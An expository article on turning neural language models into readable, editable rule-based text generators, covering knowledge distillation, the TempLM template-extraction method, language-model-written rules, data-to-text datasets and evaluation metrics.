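# Turning a Neural Language Model into a Readable, Editable Rule-Based Text Generator

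## What it means to turn a language model into rules

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. A program generates a sentence by running the network, picking a likely word or fragment, adding it to the text and running the network again. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. No single weight represents Chinese food or the name of a hotel, and each one affects a vast number of sentences. So a person who finds a bad sentence cannot fix it by finding and changing one faulty number, as an editor would correct a word. The usual remedies are to train the model further or change the prompt, then test whether the fault is gone and whether anything else has broken.

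A rule-based generator produces text by applying rules, without a neural network choosing the words. Each rule pairs an explicit condition with an action, in a form a person can read. The most common kind is a template, a sentence with named gaps, together with a test for when to use it. Turning a language model into a rule-based generator means using the model, called the teacher model, to build the rules and then, ideally, generating text without it.

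### One restaurant, written two ways

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *TempLM*, illustrate the problem with a small restaurant record. Written as fields, the named gaps that a template can draw on, it looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| name | Aromi |
| food | Chinese |
| near | the Crown Plaza Hotel |
| area | city centre |

The same facts also fit into triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object:

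- (Aromi, food, Chinese)
- (Aromi, near, the Crown Plaza Hotel)
- (Aromi, area, city centre)

The restaurant's name is now the subject of every triple. Fields suit a catalogue whose entries all share a few attributes, while triples suit data in which people, cities and films link to one another. Data-to-text is the task of expressing either format in sentences.

A minimal rule for this record is to write "[name] is a [food] restaurant in the [area]." if there is a name, a food and an area. The program checks the condition, copies the fixed words and fills in the values, which gives "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre." Delexicalising is the reverse step, which replaces the values in a finished sentence with placeholders, such as "Aromi" with [name]. Many templates are made this way.

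Even this tiny rule has faults. It leaves out the hotel, and for an Italian restaurant it writes "a Italian restaurant". Zhang and colleagues avoid this sort of error by adding "a" and "an" to the data as values of an extra field. The rule also adds the word "restaurant", which appears nowhere in the record. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, count this as added content when the record does not give the type of establishment, and Aromi could be a pub. Most readers would accept the word, but somebody has to decide whether to allow it, and a template shows what they decided.

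Neural generators go wrong in less predictable ways. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) BART, a small language model, on restaurant descriptions. They then changed the name in the record from Aromi to Starbucks, which was not in the training data. The output described the Crown Plaza Hotel as the Chinese restaurant and left out Starbucks. The template produces "Starbucks is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre." That is a silly claim about the world, but it is faithful, apart from the quibble over "restaurant", because faithfulness requires only that the input support everything in the text.

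### Distillation in three senses

The word "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network on the probabilities produced by a large one, or on the averaged probabilities of several large ones. They treated a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of another shape can learn. They wrote that people tend to identify this knowledge with the network's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a different form. Much of the useful information is in the probabilities of wrong answers. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot, and the label "car" doesn't include that difference.

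Very small probabilities barely influence training, so Hinton and colleagues flatten the distribution first. The network gives each option *i* a raw score z_i, and the probability of that option is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented scores for the word after "Aromi is a": 6 for "Chinese", 2 for "French", 1 for "Thai". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 98%, 2% and 1%. At T = 4 they are about 60%, 22% and 17%, and the ranking of the also-rans now carries some weight. The small network trains to match the flattened figures at the same temperature, often with a lesser weight on the correct labels, and afterwards runs at T = 1. On handwritten digits a large network made 67 test errors and a small one with ordinary training made 146. The small one made 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues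 then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had raised a single number, its built-in bias towards that digit.

The meaning of "distillation" soon broadened, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, already uses the word for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. When the convenient model is a set of rules, people might be doing any of three quite different things.

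Matching the teacher's probabilities keeps the rules closest to the original model. Rules have no weights to train, so the builder fills each candidate template from many records and computes the probability the teacher assigns to each resulting sentence. The builder then keeps the templates that score well. Zhang and colleagues choose their templates this way.

Copying the teacher's outputs requires only its finished text. When the student is also a neural network, this is called sequence-level distillation. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, give the loss as −log P_S(y_T | x), averaged over inputs x, which is large when the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's sentence y_T. To get rules instead, one can run the teacher on many records and delexicalise the outputs. This works even with a commercial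 model that exposes no probabilities, but it loses information, because the outputs don't show whether a wording was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

Having the teacher write the rules is different from making the rules reproduce the teacher's outputs. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, prompted Llama 3 70B to write short pieces of Python code that turn triples into a given reference sentence. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, dropped the reference sentences and had language models write and test a whole program from triples alone. Such a program draws on the model's coding skill and general command of English. Neither method compares the program's sentence about Aromi with the one the model itself would have produced,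 so the two may match but aren't guaranteed to.

### Fidelity and correctness

Fidelity and correctness are therefore separate questions. Fidelity is how closely the rules reproduce the teacher's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. Correctness is whether the text meets an outside standard, such as the record or a human reference. Fidelity may not be worth measuring for a program that a model wrote from triples. It is a goal for templates that match the teacher's probabilities or copy its outputs, but it can conflict with correctness. For example, a generator with perfect fidelity to Zhang and colleagues' BART would also call the hotel a restaurant.

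Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) made this distinction for neural students in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* A student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. They measured fidelity as the share of test inputs on which student and teacher pick the same answer, and also as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. On handwritten digits, agreement passed 99% with enough extra training images. On a harder image set, it stayed far below that, even though student and teacher had identical designs. More data increased agreement there but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was an average of three networks, accuracy rose slightly along with agreement. Whether closer agreement improves accuracy therefore seems to depend a good deal on how much better the teacher is to begin with.

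Language models show a similar gap. Ramesh and colleagues distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 19 tasks. The smaller students improved by up to 10% on average, but on mathematical problems a student's score had no statistically significant link to how often it agreed with its teacher. These students are all neural networks, some as large as their teachers. A few hundred templates have much less capacity, so they are unlikely to imitate a teacher more faithfully.

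Raw agreement can also mislead. Stanton and colleagues imagine three unrelated models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like a better copy of the strongest, though neither is a copy. As a control, they distil a second student from an independent teacher by the same procedure. If it agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from student and teacher both being right. Builders of rule-based generators could use the same check.

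Rules used to find out what a medical model has learned from its data need fidelity, even to the model's mistakes, because rules that corrected those mistakes would describe a different model. When the goal is to generate restaurant descriptions, the text needs to be correct, so it is better if the rules don't reproduce the teacher model's mistakes.

### Why people want rules, and why they stopped writing them

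A rule-based generator is appealing mostly because a person can trace an error to a particular rule or to the data, and then correct it. Warczyński and colleagues asked an experienced programmer to fix five faulty outputs from their generator without AI assistance, and the repairs took three minutes each on average. The trial was very small, but there is no comparable way to repair a sentence generated by a neural model with 70 billion weights.

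The same generator is also faster than the neural models. It produced text for the whole WebNLG test set, a standard collection of triples, in 3 seconds on one ordinary processor. Fine-tuned BART took 249 seconds on a graphics processor and 1,910 without one, and prompted Llama 3 70B took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. Writing the first 3,408 rules took almost seven hours on two graphics processors, but the builder only has to do this once.

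Rules also limit invention, meaning statements that the input record doesn't support. A filled template contains only its own fixed words and values from the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if no template contains an unsupported statement, no output will. This guarantee depends on how well the templates are inspected, because a template with "family-friendly" among its fixed words will apply that description to every restaurant. Program code has more freedom than a template, and Warczyński and colleagues did find unsupported facts in some of their generator's text. Even then, someone could have found the inventions by reading the rules.

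Hand-written generators had all these virtues but still lost ground, partly because of the labour they required. According to Novikova and colleagues, developers typically had to rebuild the text component of a spoken dialogue system for each new subject, whereas a neural system could learn from pairs of records and texts that crowd workers supply quickly. Zhang and colleagues counted 109 different combinations of fields in the restaurant records of Novikova and colleagues' dataset, and a careful author would want wording for each. Zhang and colleagues also asked ten volunteers from a computer science department to write templates for biographies. In thirty minutes, each volunteer wrote eleven on average. They had about 200 examples to work from but typically read between 5 and 20 before tiring, and some missed the rarer cases. Trained writers might well have done better, as Zhang and colleagues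 concede, but they would have had just as many examples to read.

The other reason was that templates can be too rigid, and they read badly when a value is unexpected. Novikova and colleagues promoted their dataset partly as a way to generate less "template-like" language. A language model might help with both complaints, since it can process all the examples and produce many natural phrasings.

### The datasets and the scores

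Experiments on such generators keep returning to four datasets.

- E2E holds 50,602 pairs of a restaurant record and a description, with three to eight fields in each record. Crowd workers wrote the descriptions from pictures. Novikova and colleagues checked 50 pairs and found that 40% left something out or added something.
- WebNLG pairs sets of triples from DBpedia, a large public database of facts, with texts of a clause to several sentences. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planners*, released 21,855 pairs.
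- SynthBio consists of 2,249 attribute lists for fictional people and 4,692 biographies. Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021), in *SynthBio*, had a language model draft the material and human raters edit it. Because the people do not exist, no model can do well by recalling facts about them.
- *OpenDialKG* (2019) offers 15,000 role-played conversations, with links from what the speakers say to a graph of more than a million facts. The subjects are films, music, sport and books. Some turns are chit-chat tied to no fact, as *Neural Path Hunter* (2021) notes. Lango and Dušek use the turns as texts for their triples and ignore the earlier conversation.

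The usual scores compare a generated text with one or more reference texts. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, introduced one such score as a quick substitute for human judges of translation. It measures how many of the text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. BLEU gives every word the same weight and no credit for paraphrase, so a false text can score higher than a true one. Suppose the reference is "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre." If a generator wrongly writes "French" for "Chinese", its text still matches eight of nine words and six of eight word pairs. "You can eat Chinese food at Aromi, right in the middle of town" is true but matches only four of thirteen words and one of twelve pairs.

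*BERTScore* (2019) replaces exact matching with a comparison of the vectors that a pretrained network computes for each word in its context, so that "eatery" can count towards "restaurant". But swapping a word for its opposite hardly lowers the score, according to *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021). BERTScore can also miss omissions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut the ends off summaries and found that two of BERTScore's three variants did not give them lower scores. In Lango and Dušek's WebNLG comparison, six systems of visibly different quality all scored between 0.918 and 0.931.

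BLEURT is itself a neural network, and nobody can trace its scores back to the words that caused them. Sellam, Das and Parikh (*BLEURT*, 2020) trained it first on about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered sentences and then on human ratings. On translations from 2017, its average rank correlation with human judges was about 0.63, compared with 0.32 for BLEU computed sentence by sentence. The danger is drift, meaning that a score tuned on ratings of older systems may fail to separate newer and better ones, or may misjudge text on an unfamiliar subject. Sellam and colleagues designed the first training stage to reduce that risk, and it helped in their tests.

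None of the three uses the input record. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a text can score high on BLEU or BERTScore and still contain invented facts. An accurate text can also lose points when the reference contains facts that aren't in the record. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reproduces an E2E record for The Cambridge Blue, a cheap pub near Café Brazil that serves English food. The human description praises its "delicious Tuscan Beef" at £10.50. The record mentions neither beef nor that price, so a generator that kept to the record would score lower for leaving them out.

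## Choosing the task and the form of the rules

Some writing tasks suit rules and others never will, and it is much cheaper to find out which before a language model has written three thousand of them. Reiter and Dale, in *Building applied natural language generation systems* (1997), an early guide for engineers, already discuss when to use text generation technology at all. For a generator distilled from a language model, three questions settle most cases:

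- Is the list of possible inputs closed? That is, can the builder write down in advance every kind of fact that might arrive?
- Does the input supply the facts, or does the generator have to know them?
- How much sameness will readers accept?

### Restaurants, weather and open conversation

Restaurant descriptions are well suited to this approach. Reiter (2023), in *LLMs and Data-to-text*, classes both E2E and WebNLG as simple tasks because the input is small, it fixes what the text should mean, and the output is only a sentence or two. The list of fields is closed, but the list of restaurant names can stay open because a template can copy a new name. The formats of the values also need to be fixed. Lango and Dušek's programs produced no runtime errors on WebNLG, but they produced some on other test sets with different date formats.

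The generator takes its facts from the data record, but the human-written texts a builder might want to imitate often include information that isn't in it. *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?* (Reiter, 2022) gives the example of a sports story that mentions injuries missing from the match data. A builder can quickly check for this problem by crossing out everything the data doesn't support in a few human-written texts and seeing whether the rest is still worth reading.

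Weather reports pass as well, with more work. Rule-based forecasts have been in commercial use since 1992. The input is a table of numbers, so it is closed, but the facts that readers care about are only implicit in it, and somebody has to write rules to derive them. Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, describes roughly how this worked in a system for the UK's Met Office, which aimed to cover 5,000 locations. It followed the classical design for such generators, a pipeline of five stages:

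1. Signal analysis finds patterns in the numbers. The chance of rain stays below 5% throughout.
2. Data interpretation turns patterns into messages. It will be a dry day.
3. Document planning selects, orders and links the messages. Dryness contrasts with increasing cloud.
4. Microplanning picks the words, here "staying dry" and "but".
5. Surface realisation takes care of grammar and punctuation, such as the capital letter in "Staying".

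The result is "Staying dry, but becoming cloudier from early evening and into Thursday." A restaurant generator can skip the first two stages because its record already contains the messages.

Repeating the same wording can even be an advantage in a forecast. When Reiter's group built SumTime, a weather forecast generator, they found that human forecasters disagreed about what "by evening" meant. One meant midnight in 80 of 91 uses, while another meant 6 pm in 27 of 34. SumTime avoided the phrase and kept to ones like "by midnight", which everybody used the same way. People who get weekly reports on their driving are less tolerant of repetition, so Reiter recommends varying the words there, for instance by switching between "twice" and "on two occasions".

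Open conversation meets none of the three criteria. A user can type anything, so nobody can list the inputs. Answering a question like "Is Aromi any good for a first date?" requires knowledge that no record contains. People also notice when they get the same reply twice in five minutes. Reiter says that rule-based systems are rare wherever the input is text.

Narrower conversations can suit a rule-based generator if another component first reduces the user's words to a closed list. Facebook deployed a weather assistant in which a question about next weekend reached the text generator as a small structured record: a low of 20, a high of 45, sun on Saturday, rain on Sunday, and a marker that the last two contrast. Rules can handle that record, but the component that interprets the question still has to deal with open-ended language.

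### Four forms of rule

The best form for the rules depends a great deal on who will edit them, because they will need editing. *Maintaining NLG Systems* (Reiter, 2024) reports that readers sometimes preferred SumTime's forecasts to human ones, and that a forecasting company used the system daily. The company then wanted bug fixes, new data sources and options for its clients, but the academics couldn't keep up, and the company eventually dropped the system.

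**Whole-sentence templates** are the easiest rules to read, because each one is a sentence with a few gaps. People who know the subject but can't program can edit them, and many like to do it in Excel. Templates work badly when other words depend on the value in the gap, as with "walk" or "walks" and "he" or "she". Rewording the sentence can avoid some of these problems. For example, "N iterations were run" is ungrammatical when N is 1, so Reiter suggests "Number of iterations run: N" in *NLG vs. Templates* (1995).

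The number of branches in a template multiplies as the template makes more distinctions. Reiter gives a template for a basketball score with three branches, one for a win by each team and one for a draw. Using "destroyed" for a margin of 20 points or more and "edged" for a margin under 5 raises the number to seven. The seven-branch version in the book's preprint has bugs, even though an expert wrote it and each branch is readable. A draw comes out as a narrow win for team A. If team B wins by 12 points, the text has team B defeating itself, because that branch uses team B's name in both gaps.

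A large collection can also become useless to its users. Reiter quotes a 1991 account of an organisation with close to 1,000 form letters for different financial situations, whose hurried staff tended to use only 10 to 20 of them.

**Grammars** store smaller pieces and leave word forms to a separate component, the realiser. Given "Mary", "chase", the past tense and "the monkey", a realiser produces "Mary chased the monkey". This makes sweeping changes easy. For example, moving every date to the start of its sentence, as in "In 1995, a severe winter is expected", is simple in almost any grammar-based system, but with templates it may mean rewriting many fragments.

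Editing a grammar takes someone who knows programming and some linguistics. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems* (2026), Simonazzi and Dal Palù show that language models can draft the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. One model writes example sentences, such as "I have been studying English for five years" and another with "since 2010". A second identifies the pattern, which is "for" with durations and "since" with dates. A third translates the pattern into Prolog, and a person checks the work. The models' part of this job cost about two euro cents. Simonazzi and Dal Palù also report more varied text and less manual work, but don't quantify either. Some drafts were too general, and more abstract rules needed stricter checking. Rules can also trigger one another in a loop. A grammar therefore grows more slowly than a set of templates,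 but each addition can affect sentences its author didn't anticipate.

Van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune (2005), in *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation*, reject the view, once common among researchers, that grammars are "real" generation and templates an inferior substitute. They argue that template systems can have rules for agreement and that many "real" systems take shortcuts. They had built template systems themselves, including GoalGetter, which reports football matches in Dutch. Each GoalGetter template contains a sentence's grammatical structure, a condition for using it, and functions that fill the gaps. Depending on the context, the gap for a scorer might be filled with "Kluivert", "the striker" or "he". To say that two players got a red card, the system uses a separate template, whose condition requires a joint subject in the gap.

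They are right about what templates can do in principle, but as they acknowledge, the size of the fixed pieces of text still matters. Long templates handle idioms well, but a builder needs many of them. Short ones recombine freely, but a reader can't tell from them what the finished sentence will be. A language model makes long templates easy to write, but somebody still has to read them all.

**General program code** can express anything a computer can work out, including counts, comparisons and date arithmetic, but the output sentence may not appear anywhere in the code. A typical program of Lango and Dušek's groups the triples by subject, attaches modifiers, builds a clause and then polishes it into a sentence, so the wording is scattered over several functions. The programs are short, averaging 168 lines, but only a programmer can edit them. How code grows depends on how it is organised.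 Warczyński and colleagues collected thousands of small rules written for particular examples, while Lango and Dušek had one program written for each subject area. Changing a shared function avoids repeated edits but can break sentences elsewhere. Reiter describes the same problem in large rule sets of every kind, and adds that the hardest part is getting many optional messages to read as one story. Ten optional messages allow 1,024 combinations, not counting their order.

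**Graphs of conversation turns** suit scripted dialogue. Each node holds something the system says, and each outgoing arrow carries a condition on the user's answer. Anyone who can follow a flowchart can edit one. Graphs work badly when users change the subject, answer two questions at once or return to an earlier point, because every such move needs its own arrow. They also grow quickly. With three possible answers at each turn, five turns produce 243 separate branches unless some rejoin. Graphs grow further when the system has to remember facts. For example, if a refund script must behave differently depending on whether the customer has proved their identity, found the order number and asked before, a plain graph needs up to eight copies of the same node. Most designers would store those facts in variables, but then the graph alone no longer determines what happens next.

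Mixtures of templates and code are common and usually sensible. A template such as "You sped [count] on [street]." can call one small function that returns "once", "twice" or "three times" and another that adds the city if the street name is ambiguous. The writer edits the sentence, and a programmer maintains the functions.

### What can stay neural

A builder may keep a neural network for part of the job. The most limited use is to have it choose among fixed templates, as Zhang and colleagues do. The output is as faithful as the templates, whichever one the network chooses. However, people can't see why it chose a template, so an editor who dislikes the choice can delete or reword the template, but there is no readable condition to correct.

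Another option is a neural fallback, in which a language model answers whenever no rule fires. This suits chatbots, since users will always type something unexpected. But if rules cover 95% of messages, the remaining 5% are probably the oddest, and inspecting the rules can't show how the model will answer them. In Facebook's weather assistant, the rules were the fallback. A neural model wrote the text, a checking tool looked for possible errors, and a rule-based generator took over if the tool found any. This is safer where mistakes are serious, provided the checker is good, but the rules have to cover every input that the neural model might get wrong.

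The remaining option is to write the rules in plain language and have a language model carry them out. Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, derives such rules from 60 customer-service dialogues about refunds and returns. A language model first scored each dialogue from 0 to 4 on ten named dimensions, such as how complete the identity check was. It scored the human agent's reply on ten others, such as attention to verification. Wang fitted a regression to predict the reply's scores from the dialogue's scores, then approximated it with a small decision tree. Each of the tree's seven paths became one conditional instruction, which gives "primary emphasis" to topics with a predicted score of 3 or more and leaves out those below 1. The language model writes each reply from the dialogue and all seven rules.

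With the rules, 29 of 30 replies succeeded, compared with 28 for a basic prompt. Success meant taking the right next step, following policy and inventing nothing. The same language model wrote and judged the replies, and a difference of one reply is far too small to show that the rules help. With an earlier wording, 18 replies succeeded, compared with 25 for the basic prompt. This was partly because instructions to stress a topic could lead the model to add details that the dialogue didn't support. Wang then added a constraint against unsupported facts to both prompts. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the judging, but that constraint seems more important than the seven rules.

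The rules may also have captured little. When Wang used the underlying regression to pick the real reply from 15 candidates, it did no better on average than predicting the same typical reply for every dialogue. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the real reply always comes first, was 0.284 for the regression and 0.288 for the constant guess.

Even much better rules would leave the language model that executes them as opaque as before. In a program, the condition in "If identity verification is incomplete, ask for the missing details" might be a test of whether a field called "verified" is false. The computer evaluates it the same way every time, and an editor can trace a wrong reply to the test, the field or the fixed words. When a language model carries out the instruction, its weights determine whether "I gave you my postcode earlier" counts as verification, whether another rule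 takes priority, and which words the customer sees. Wang acknowledges that this inference still happens inside the model. Deleting a rule may not remove the behaviour, since the model handled 28 of the 30 dialogues without any rules.

So a person who reads the seven rules knows what Wang asked for, but has to run the model to find out what it does. That may be acceptable for open-ended input, because anyone can edit the instructions and the model copes with paraphrase. But the system is still a prompted language model, and Reiter points out that suppliers of closed models keep updating them, which can break a working system. The same seven rules could start to produce different replies even though nobody had edited them.

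## Extracting templates with the model's own probabilities

Turning a language model into a set of fixed, readable rules requires choosing which of its many possible sentences to keep. Zhang and colleagues' system, TempLM, makes most of these choices using the probabilities of a teacher model, a fine-tuned BART. It produces about 500 templates for restaurants, or 80 for biographies. This method is close to distillation in Hinton and colleagues' original sense.

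### One likely sentence per record

TempLM looks for the set of templates T that gives the highest value of

E_d [ max_{t ∈ T} log p(F(t, d) | d) ], subject to |T| ≤ B

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- d is an input record, such as the one for Aromi, and t is a template.
- F(t, d) is the sentence that results from filling t with the values in d.
- p(F(t, d) | d) is the probability that someone describing d would write exactly that sentence. Its logarithm is 0 for a certainty and more negative the less likely the sentence is.
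- max_{t ∈ T} takes the best-scoring template in the set for that record and ignores the others.
- E_d is the average over records.
- B is a budget, the largest number of templates the set may contain. It keeps the set small enough for people to read.

Nobody can compute p, because it describes human writers in general. Zhang and colleagues instead use p_θ, the probability that fine-tuned BART assigns, and treat it as the true probability, so BART's mistakes can carry over into the templates.

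Because the formula takes a maximum, the generator needs only one likely sentence per record, which makes the problem much easier. Human writers turn a customer rating of "3 out of 5" into "3 stars" or "average", and they arrange the other facts in many different orders. A generator that had to reproduce every likely description would need a template for each variation.

Sequence-level distillation takes a similar shortcut by training a student to copy the teacher's finished text. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) reported that this worked well for translation, though they conceded that a single output "seems like a poor approximation" of everything the teacher might write. They believed that much of the teacher's probability lay in that one sentence.

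The drawback is less variety. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) measured this by distilling a language model with 1.7 billion weights into one with 360 million, then distilling that model into one with 135 million. As the teacher became more selective, the student's text became more precise but covered less of the range of possible text. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a single restaurant listing, but someone who reads many listings in a row may find them repetitive.

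### From the teacher's sentences to templates

There are too many possible sets of templates to try them all, so TempLM groups the records and looks for good templates within each group. It puts restaurant records with the same fields together, which gives 109 groups. Biographies have 78 possible fields, so few people would share an exact combination. TempLM groups them by occupation instead, which gives eight groups. Each group also supplies the readable condition of a rule, such as "use these templates if the record has a name, a food, a nearby landmark and an area".

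BART learns the task from pairs of records and human descriptions. To test the method on little data, Zhang and colleagues kept only ten pairs for each combination of fields, or 1,090 out of about 42,000. They then recombined values from different restaurants until each combination had 50 records. The new records need no human descriptions because BART writes the descriptions itself. Zhang and colleagues did not recombine values for the biographies.

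Next, the program delexicalises BART's sentences by searching each one for the values in its record.

This takes considerable preparation, because a text search finds only values that appear in the same form in the data and the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow several values per field, such as "Aromi" and "aromi", and for the biographies they add extra fields for number words and for "is", "are", "was" and "were". They split dates into day, month and year so that a template can use any format. The gender field determines the pronouns and the choice between "son" and "daughter". E2E records whether a place is family-friendly as "yes" or "no", which don't fit into a sentence, so they replace "yes" with "family friendly" or "family-friendly".

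The search still misses paraphrases. If the record has "Chinese" and the sentence has "food from China", the search finds no match, so "China" stays in the template and appears in the text for every restaurant in the group. Zhang and colleagues call such a leftover value a "lexicalised value".

A teacher's sentences should have fewer such leftover values than human-written ones, because a fine-tuned model tends to use common phrasings. *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022), which is about translation, describes teacher-written training data as less complex and more deterministic than the original data. On E2E, 37.4% of templates made from human descriptions contained a leftover value, compared with 21.4% of those made from BART's.

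Newer models can also be very regular, but their regularities don't always yield templates. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that a handful of patterns matched between 83% and 90% of the replies from three language models to people seeking empathy. The patterns are sequences of conversational moves, such as paraphrasing the person's problem and then validating their feelings. A builder could use them to plan a reply but would still need a way to choose its wording.

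### Scoring two templates by hand

TempLM then tests how well each template t works for the rest of its group. Its score is the average of log p_θ(F(t, d) | d) over the records d in that group.

Suppose the text search missed the word "Chinese" in one of BART's sentences and caught it in another. The group now has two candidates:

- Template A: "[name] is a Chinese restaurant in the [area]."
- Template B: "[name] is a [food] restaurant in the [area]."

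The program fills both with each restaurant's values and uses BART to compute the probability of each resulting sentence. The probabilities below and the second and third restaurants are invented.

| Record | Template A | Log | Template B | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aromi, Chinese | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Le Jardin, French | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| Siam House, Thai | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
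| Average | | −6.45 | | −1.94 |

Template B wins easily. Both templates produce the same sentence for Aromi, so a test on that record alone could not have separated them.

A plain average of the probabilities would be about 7% for A and 15% for B, so A would look nearly half as good as B. Averaging the logarithms penalises near-impossible sentences much more heavily. Converted back to probabilities, these averages are about 0.16% for A and 14% for B.

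The test also needs a varied group. If nine out of ten restaurants were Chinese and had Aromi's score, and the tenth was Le Jardin, template A would average −2.37 and could score higher than a sound template with slightly unusual wording. Recombining the values makes a lopsided group less likely.

TempLM keeps the five best templates in each restaurant group and the ten best in each biography group, then removes duplicates. This is simpler than the original objective, which rewards a set whose templates suit different records. Because TempLM scores each template separately by its average, the five it keeps may be nearly the same sentence, and it will probably drop a template that is excellent for a few records but poor for the rest.

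### Repairing weak words

A long template may be fine apart from one or two words, and discarding it would waste the rest. So TempLM also scores templates word by word. For each word or field, it averages across records the log-probability that BART assigns, given the record and the preceding words. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "Chinese" in template A has a probability of 0.9 for Aromi, 0.0005 for Le Jardin and 0.001 for Siam House. The average log-probability is −4.87, well below the cut-off of −2 that Zhang and colleagues use for restaurants.

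A parser divides the template into phrases, and the program cuts out any phrase whose average is below the cut-off. It cuts whole phrases because several bad words often stand together. If it replaced them one at a time, the remaining bad words would influence each replacement.

A second BART model fills the gaps. Zhang and colleagues trained it by hiding up to ten consecutive words in a description and having it predict them from the words on both sides. This model writes text for one record, but the text in a template must suit the whole group, so they generate it with a method they call consensus beam search.

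Ordinary beam search, as described in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, extends each with possible next words, and retains those with the highest total log-probability. Consensus beam search can also extend a sentence with a field. A field's probability for each record is the probability of that record's value for the field. The search averages each candidate's score over many records, so a continuation that suits only some of them tends to be dropped.

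If we reuse the figures above for simplicity, "Chinese" scores −4.87 in the gap in "[name] is a ___ restaurant in the [area]". The field [food] becomes "Chinese", "French" and "Thai" in turn. If these have probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9, the field scores −0.12, so the search chooses it. A word such as "popular", with a probability of 0.02 for all three restaurants, would score −3.91, which is better than "Chinese", even though no record mentions popularity. The search finds wording that is probable across the group. Such wording usually fits the data, but the search doesn't check it against the records.

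In an example from the biographies, the word scores flagged the leftover value "south korea" and an ungrammatical "married". The repair replaced the country with fields and inserted "was". Correct words after "and" often scored poorly too, because a sentence can continue in many ways there and a left-to-right model gives each continuation a low probability. The second model also uses the words that follow, and it typically leaves such passages unchanged.

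### What each step contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed the steps one by one to see what each contributed. The table gives averages over three runs. Its first row is a baseline that delexicalises the human descriptions instead of BART's, and each later row adds one step to the row above.

| Version | Restaurant templates | With leftover values | BLEU, E2E | BLEU, SynthBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
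| Human text, delexicalised | 978 | 37.4% | 52.1 | 36.6 |
| BART's text, delexicalised | 2,047 | 21.4% | 64.0 | 36.4 |
| Best-scoring templates only | 534 | 12.1% | 61.4 | 35.2 |
| Weak words repaired | 472 | 5.2% | 61.5 | 40.3 |

Most of the set's readability comes from scoring, which cuts the number of restaurant templates by about three quarters and nearly halves the share with leftover values. Scoring also lowers BLEU on E2E by 2.6 points, presumably because some discarded templates suited particular records better than the remaining ones do.

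Repair halves the number of leftover values again but has almost no effect on BLEU for restaurants. For biographies it adds 5.1 points, and using BART's sentences instead of human ones made no real difference there until the repair step. The restaurant descriptions average about 20 words and the biographies 93, so a biography template has many more places where a value can be left in. A builder with short texts could reasonably leave repair out at first, which is easy to try with Zhang and colleagues' published code because selection and repair are separate scripts.

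The figure of 472 templates may not be exact. Zhang and colleagues report 471.7 ± 62.9 for both the number of templates and the number of omissions on the E2E test set, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake. Elsewhere they say there are fewer than 500 templates, and the difference is not important.

The advantage over human text also depends on having few examples. When Zhang and colleagues used the full E2E training set, delexicalising the human descriptions gave a BLEU score of 58.2, slightly above TempLM's 57.4. But delexicalisation needed 39,964 templates, compared with TempLM's 509. That is too many for anyone to read, and choosing among them took hours.

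### What the teacher still decides

TempLM fixes the wording, but it still runs BART for every text it produces. For a new record, the program uses the fields or the occupation to find the right group of templates, which a person could do just as well. It then fills in every template in that group. Where a field has several possible values, such as "is" and "was", BART picks the most probable one in context. To save time, it compares only the first fragment of each value, so it probably can't distinguish "family friendly" from "family-friendly", though that hardly matters. BART then computes the probability of each text, and the program outputs the most probable one.

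These choices matter. In another baseline, Zhang and colleagues took the templates from human text and replaced BART's decisions with a rule-based procedure. BLEU fell from 52.1 to 45.3 on E2E and from 36.6 to 14.1 on SynthBio. They did not try this with TempLM's own templates, which have fewer leftover values and might lose less quality, but it would be unwise to assume that those templates would work as well without the network.

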